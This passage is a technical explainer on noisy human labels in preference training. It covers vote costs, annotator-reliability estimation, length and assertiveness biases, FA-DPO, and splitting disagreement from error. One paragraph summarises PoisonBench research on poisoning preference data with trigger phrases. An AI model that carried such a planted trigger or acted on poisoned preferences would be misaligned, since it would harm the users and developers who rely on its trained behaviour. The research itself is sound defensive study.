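| 30% | 21.6% | 6.3 | 9.3 | 1.0 judgement |
| 40% | 35.2% | 25 | 34 | 0.7 judgements |

If judgements are the only expense, it is always better to label new pairs than to relabel old ones. For the same precision, taking the majority of three labels per pair costs 12/(3 − s²)² times as much as using single labels, where s = 1 − 2ε and ε is the flip rate. This ratio is at least 4/3.

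The last column includes the cost of finding a prompt and producing two responses. At a flip rate of 20%, three votes become cheaper once a new pair costs more than 1.7 times as much as a judgement. That is unlikely for ordinary chat, where a model can produce responses almost for free, but plausible when the prompts come from doctors or the responses are long research reports.

Repeated votes are also worth collecting for a small set of trusted pairs. Five votes on each of 50 pairs would take 250 judgements and leave about three wrong labels at a flip rate of 20%. That would be enough to start a method like PerpCorrect or to compare trained models more reliably. The 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule may also understate the value of repeated votes if the model memorises individual labels.

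A developer can instead buy extra votes only for suspicious pairs. With RW-DPO's detection rates at 20% flips, two more votes on each flagged pair would add 0.31 judgements per pair and lower the overall error rate from 20% to about 16.4%. This takes 2.9 judgements per clean label, almost the same as labelling new pairs once each. The extra votes are the better choice if creating a new pair costs more than about a fifth as much as a judgement, and a more accurate detector would make them more worthwhile.

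Majority votes exaggerate preferences on close pairs. If 73% of annotators truly prefer A, a majority of three picks A 82% of the time, which turns a true margin of 1 into 1.5. Training on all three votes avoids this and keeps the difference between a 2–1 split and a unanimous choice.

### Learning which annotators to trust

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate the annotators' accuracy and the right answers together. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this approach to preference pairs with three possible answers: A, B or a tie. Each annotator has a table giving the probability of each answer for each true preference. The method alternates between two steps until the estimates settle:

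1. Using the current tables, compute how probable each true preference is for every pair, given all the answers it received.
2. Treat those probabilities as fractional right answers, and recompute each annotator's table and the overall share of each preference.

For example, suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and ties don't occur. If the first picks A and the others pick B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the more accurate annotator outweighs the other two.

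Huang and colleagues then weight each training pair by how strongly the reliable annotators agree, adding up the annotators' accuracies instead of multiplying their odds. In the example, A gets 0.9 out of 2.1, or 43%, so the method would train towards A but with almost the lowest possible weight. The minimum is one half, which is the weight an evenly split pair gets.

The Dawid–Skene method needs several annotators to label many of the same pairs. Crowd-BT (Chen et al., 2013) can work with less overlap because it links annotators through the rewards. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* explains that Crowd-BT amounts to the exact likelihood with one reliability for each annotator. Hundreds of labels from one annotator can reveal carelessness that a single label could not.

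*RE-PO* (2026) builds a similar estimate into policy training. It alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and training with those probabilities as weights. The method provably recovers each annotator's reliability if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and every update uses the full dataset. In the paper's experiments, the method raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by up to 7.0%. Cho and colleagues found no such gain when they ran it with one set of settings across several datasets and models. Its win rate against DPO averaged 49.2% in their tests.

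All these estimates assume that annotators make mistakes independently. If most of them share a mistake, the method will treat it as the correct label and lower its estimated accuracy for the annotators who were right.

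## What if the errors are not random?

Random flips pull every learned margin towards zero, but they don't create a preference for long answers or a confident tone. When annotators' errors depend on such features, the model learns to prefer those features as if people had wanted them, and extra labels from the same annotators contain the same errors.

Suppose the better response in every pair has a true margin of 2, and in half of the pairs it is the longer one. Annotators flip 10% of labels when the better response is longer and 40% when it is shorter, perhaps because a long answer looks thorough. By the flip formula, the better response wins 80.5% of the recorded comparisons when it is longer and 57.6% when it is shorter, which correspond to margins of 1.42 and 0.31.

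A reward model that scores quality and length separately can fit both margins exactly. Its score for quality is the average of the two margins, 0.86, and its bonus for the longer response is half the difference between them, 0.55. If the same 25% average flip rate applied evenly to all pairs, the score for quality would be 0.80 and there would be no length bonus. Compared with even errors, the uneven errors barely change the score for quality, but they add a preference for longer responses that no annotator has.

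When β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.55 multiplies the odds of the longer of two equally good responses by about 250. If the model's quality score scales proportionally for smaller differences in quality, the model also ranks a longer response above a shorter one that is up to 1.3 points better.

More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. With 1,000 pairs, the estimated length bonus is 0.55 ± 0.14, and with 100,000 pairs the uncertainty falls to 0.014. Held-out labels don't expose the problem either, because they contain the same kind of errors. The model with the length bonus therefore predicts them better than the true reward would.

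Correcting for a single flip rate makes the bonus larger. These are the values that the exact likelihood gives:

| Assumed flip rate | Value of quality | Length bonus | Bonus relative to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 0.86 | 0.55 | 64% |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.65 | 66% |
| 10% | 1.19 | 0.81 | 68% |
| 15% | 1.56 | 1.11 | 72% |
| 25% (the true average) | no limit | no limit | approaches 100% |

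At an assumed flip rate of 25%, no response should win more than 75% of its comparisons. But the better response wins 80.5% when it is longer, so training keeps raising both values to fit the excess.

Using the right error rate for each group, 10% and 40%, gives the correct values of 2 for quality and 0 for length. But the developer has to know that length causes errors, because annotators who make no errors and value quality at 0.86 and length at 0.55 would produce exactly the same labels. In that case, the length bonus would be correct.

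The learned preference reverses on pairs where the flip rate exceeds one half. If annotators flip 60% of labels when the better response is shorter, that response wins only 42% of those comparisons and gets a margin of −0.31. Extra votes per pair make this worse, since the majority of three labels with a 60% error rate is wrong 65% of the time.

Deliberate poisoning is the extreme case, because an attacker chooses which labels to corrupt and can keep the average error rate low. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 language models and found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned preference data and the attack's effect. Larger models were not always more resistant, and the effect spread to trigger phrases absent from the poisoned data.

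### Confident wording hides factual mistakes

Human errors seem to lean in one direction. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound either assertive or cautious. Crowd workers marked the errors in each response, and the authors checked about 300 of the responses themselves. The table gives the share of responses in which each group found an error.

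| Style | Factual errors: crowd workers | Factual errors: authors | Misstating the request: crowd workers | Misstating the request: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd workers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, although the authors found the most there. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because in a related experiment by the same team, workers marked down responses written for a different prompt more than 97% of the time.

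The authors' own labels are an imperfect standard. The authors also checked only about 60 responses in each style, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% may be partly due to chance. The gap between the two groups on assertive responses is too large to be explained by chance.

Factual errors also had little influence on the overall quality scores given by separate groups of workers. A refusal to answer lowered the score far more than a false statement did. Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68, although good responses may simply sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues suspect that training on such scores makes models more assertive, but their evidence comes from comparing models that also differed in other ways.

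The false claims that Song and colleagues found in top-rated HelpSteer2 responses support the same conclusion. Both studies used ratings of individual responses, but if annotators miss errors as often when they choose between a confident falsehood and a hedged truth, they may well pick the falsehood most of the time. The flip rate on those pairs would then be above one half, even if the dataset's average flip rate were low.

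### When annotators contradict themselves

Annotators sometimes give different answers to the same question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the source of the earlier PRISM figures, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this inconsistency also has a direction, rather than being purely random.

Part of the evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words.

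| Request | Average rating, first wording | Second wording | Ratings that differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of annotators changed their rating of the app request by over 30 points, but the changes mostly cancelled, as random errors would, and the average moved by only one point. About as many changed their rating of the reactor request, but its average fell by 15 points. Hiring more annotators would not remove that shift, because it comes from the wording.

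Evidence from exact repeats is more limited. The team found 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The team judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, and that in 14 the annotator had formed a preference on the spot. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these numbers don't show how often people contradict themselves.

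Ghafouri and colleagues also split the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The less consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average. According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Their appendix describes a simulation with panels of five annotators. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. One would expect changes in both cases if one half is stricter than the other.

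The measure of consistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, and it doesn't use repeated prompts. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 looks more consistent than someone who rates a request for safety advice differently from a request for instructions, so some of the "inconsistent" annotators may have read the prompts more carefully.

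This evidence consists only of ratings, not choices between two responses, and the study did not measure any effect on a trained model. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

They also discuss several objections, including that a richer noise model, with separate settings for each annotator and item, could absorb these patterns. They reply that a person with no opinion and a person who weighs two good reasons differently on different days need different treatment, and that ordinary noise models are badly suited to errors that lean in one direction. The length example supports both sides, because a richer model does recover the right reward, but only if someone has specified which pattern is an error.

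Another objection is that current practice works well enough because inconsistencies average out in a large dataset. This objection fits the app request but not the reactor request. Ghafouri and colleagues answer sceptics who blame inattention by pointing out that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. They concede that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in the data developers use, or how much it affects the resulting models.

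### Letting the flip rate vary from pair to pair

If errors depend on the pair, the flip rate in the training loss can too. Xu and colleagues do this in FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), which keeps the exact likelihood but gives each pair x its own flip rate:

ε(x) = σ(ω₀ + ω · h(x)).

Here h(x) is a list of six numbers that describe the pair, and ω and ω₀ are weights the method learns. The list covers the responses' length, log-probability under the policy, and implicit DPO reward, giving the average of the two responses' values and the absolute difference between them for each.

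Unlike the losses with a single flip rate below one half, FA-DPO can treat a label as probably flipped. If ε(x) is 0.7 and the policy has no preference between the responses, the weight on the label is −0.2, so training moves the policy towards the rejected response. The method first trains the flip model, then alternates between short runs of updates to it and to the policy. With 20% flips on Golden HH, the cleaner version of Anthropic's dataset, the initial phase raised the win rate from 53–77% to 70–83%, depending on the length of the alternating runs.

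It is hard to learn the reward and the flip rates from the same labels. A pair whose better response wins 57.6% of the time could have a reward margin of 2 and a 40% flip rate, or a margin of 0.31 and no flips. Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO finds the same policy as training on clean labels if the flip rates are right, and that it finds the right flip rates if the policy already predicts the true preferences. Neither proof covers the case a developer faces, in which the flip rates and the true preferences are both unknown at the start.

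In practice, the separation depends on restricting the flip model's input to six numbers, while the policy processes the full text. This restriction also limits which errors FA-DPO can represent. Its length features measure how much the two responses differ in length but not which one is longer, so it can't use length alone to give the two groups in the length example different flip rates.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated errors. A randomly initialised model gave each pair a flip score based on features of the same kind. The researchers reversed every label whose score passed a threshold, and tuned the scores to flip the desired share of labels. In these tests, FA-DPO could use only the length features. The table shows the results with 40% of labels flipped. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the policy ranks correctly, and the win rate compares the policy with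 the same model before preference training.

| Model and data | Accuracy: DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO | Win rate: DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9 | 54.1 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, Golden HH | 58.6 | 62.0 | 98.8 | 26.9 | 54.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0 | 66.6 | 78.9 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1 | 64.4 | 78.5 | 35.4 | 45.0 | 59.0 |

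The other methods, including label smoothing, rDPO and ROPO, were all much less accurate than FA-DPO. The results are strong evidence that a loss that assumes a single flip rate performs poorly when errors are concentrated. They are weaker evidence that FA-DPO would correct real annotators' errors, because the simulation flipped each label with certainty or not at all, following a rule much like the one FA-DPO is designed to learn. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, FA-DPO was even more accurate with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, possibly because a large block of reversed labels is easier to recognise.

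The test without added flips is closer to real use. In that test, Pythia-1B's win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.9% with FA-DPO and 67.0% with DPO. On Golden HH, it was 88.7% with FA-DPO and 87.0% with DPO. FA-DPO did raise accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1%, so it may have found some errors in the original labels.

### Is a disagreement an error?

All these corrections assume one true preference to recover. Suppose 65% of people always prefer response A and 35% always prefer B. With one label per person, 65% of the labels favour A. A population in which everyone prefers A but makes mistakes 35% of the time produces the same split.

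If 65% of labels favor A, a developer who assumes a 35% flip rate will conclude that everyone prefers A, and the exact likelihood will then push A's margin up without limit. If the population is really split, this correction ignores the third of people who prefer the other response. Plain DPO learns a margin of 0.62 instead, although with a low β the policy can still almost never produce the minority's preferred response, as in the earlier two-response example.

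Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, argue that disagreement carries information. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. These users would generally rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

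Ordinary preference learning provably combines groups of annotators with different preferences by Borda count, the measure from the earlier discussion of ranking. This count records which response each person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Even with unlimited data, no method can always recover the ordering by average reward from comparisons alone. Because Borda voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, annotators who want to influence the model have a reason to mislabel pairs on purpose.

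In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one response is better than another by half a point for 90% of people. The other 10% find it offensive and rate it 10.5 points worse. On average it is 0.6 points worse, but it gets 56% of the labels, so DPO learns a margin of 0.24 in its favour. A correction that assumes 20% of labels are flipped would raise that margin to 0.41.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that the labels for a response conflict. They tested this on Anthropic's dataset, where annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and they left out of the training data which criterion applied to each pair. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. One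 version of the new method did worse, at 32.1%, when it used the average of each range. When it used the bottom 1% point instead, which penalises disputed responses, the figure fell to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was then 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

Treating the conflicting labels as errors and removing them would have discarded the information that led to that improvement. However, the experiment tested only reward models, and the conflict came from two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people.

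Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who want models to reflect different people's values instead of a single average, have suggested using such information to personalise the policy or to train a mixture of policies for different types of people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to moving from an election with one winner to an election with several.

There is also a good case for treating much disagreement as error. Many questions have right answers, and a model shouldn't invent citations because a minority of people trust them. In the earlier summarisation study, the OpenAI researchers resolved most of their disagreements by discussing them. Personalising a model for the person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would mean fitting it to noise. Strong feelings aren't a safe guide either, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering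 to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Where stable disagreements come from vague guidelines, Ghafouri and colleagues would improve the guidelines rather than personalise the model.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking people to label the same pair twice can show whether they disagree with each other or make random errors. People who are split but make no errors will repeat their first answer every time, while people who all agree but have an independent 35% chance of error on each label will contradict themselves in 2 × 0.65 × 0.35, or 45.5%, of repeats.

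Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into an exact rule. Count a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1. Let μ be the average label across the population, and let τ be the variance between annotators in their own long-run averages. Two labels disagree with a probability of one half of (1 − the average of their product). That average is μ² for two different people and μ² + τ for the same person asked twice. Therefore

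disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = τ/2.

In every population below, 65% of labels favour A and two different people disagree 45.5% of the time. Only the repeats differ.

| Population | Same person gives two different answers |
|---|---|
| 65% always pick A, 35% always pick B | 0% |
| 69% prefer A, 31% prefer B, everyone errs 10% of the time | 18% |
| 30% always pick A, 70% have no preference and pick at random | 35% |
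| Everyone prefers A and errs 35% of the time | 45.5% |

Repeats alone can't distinguish some populations. A population in which 77% prefer A, 23% prefer B and everyone errs 23% of the time would also give a figure of 35%, like the population where most people have no preference. To tell them apart, the developer has to let annotators say that they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and this option together are enough to determine the average preference, the stable disagreement and the share of answers that express no preference. They checked the result only on simulated data.

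The test requires repeating only some of the pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their answer. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. These repeats are too few to classify individual pairs, but averaged over many pairs they can show how much of a dataset's disagreement is stable.

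Response times could provide similar information without repeats. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model in which people gather evidence until they reach a threshold, so strong preferences lead to quick choices. Under that model, choices and response times together reveal the average preference of a mixed group, which choices alone cannot. The proof assumes everyone has the same threshold, but in practice some annotators are more cautious than others.

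Stable answers can still be wrong. A crowd worker who trusts a confident falsehood today will probably trust it again next week, and that label would count as a lasting preference under the repeat test. Catching this kind of error requires checking the claims in the responses against an outside source.
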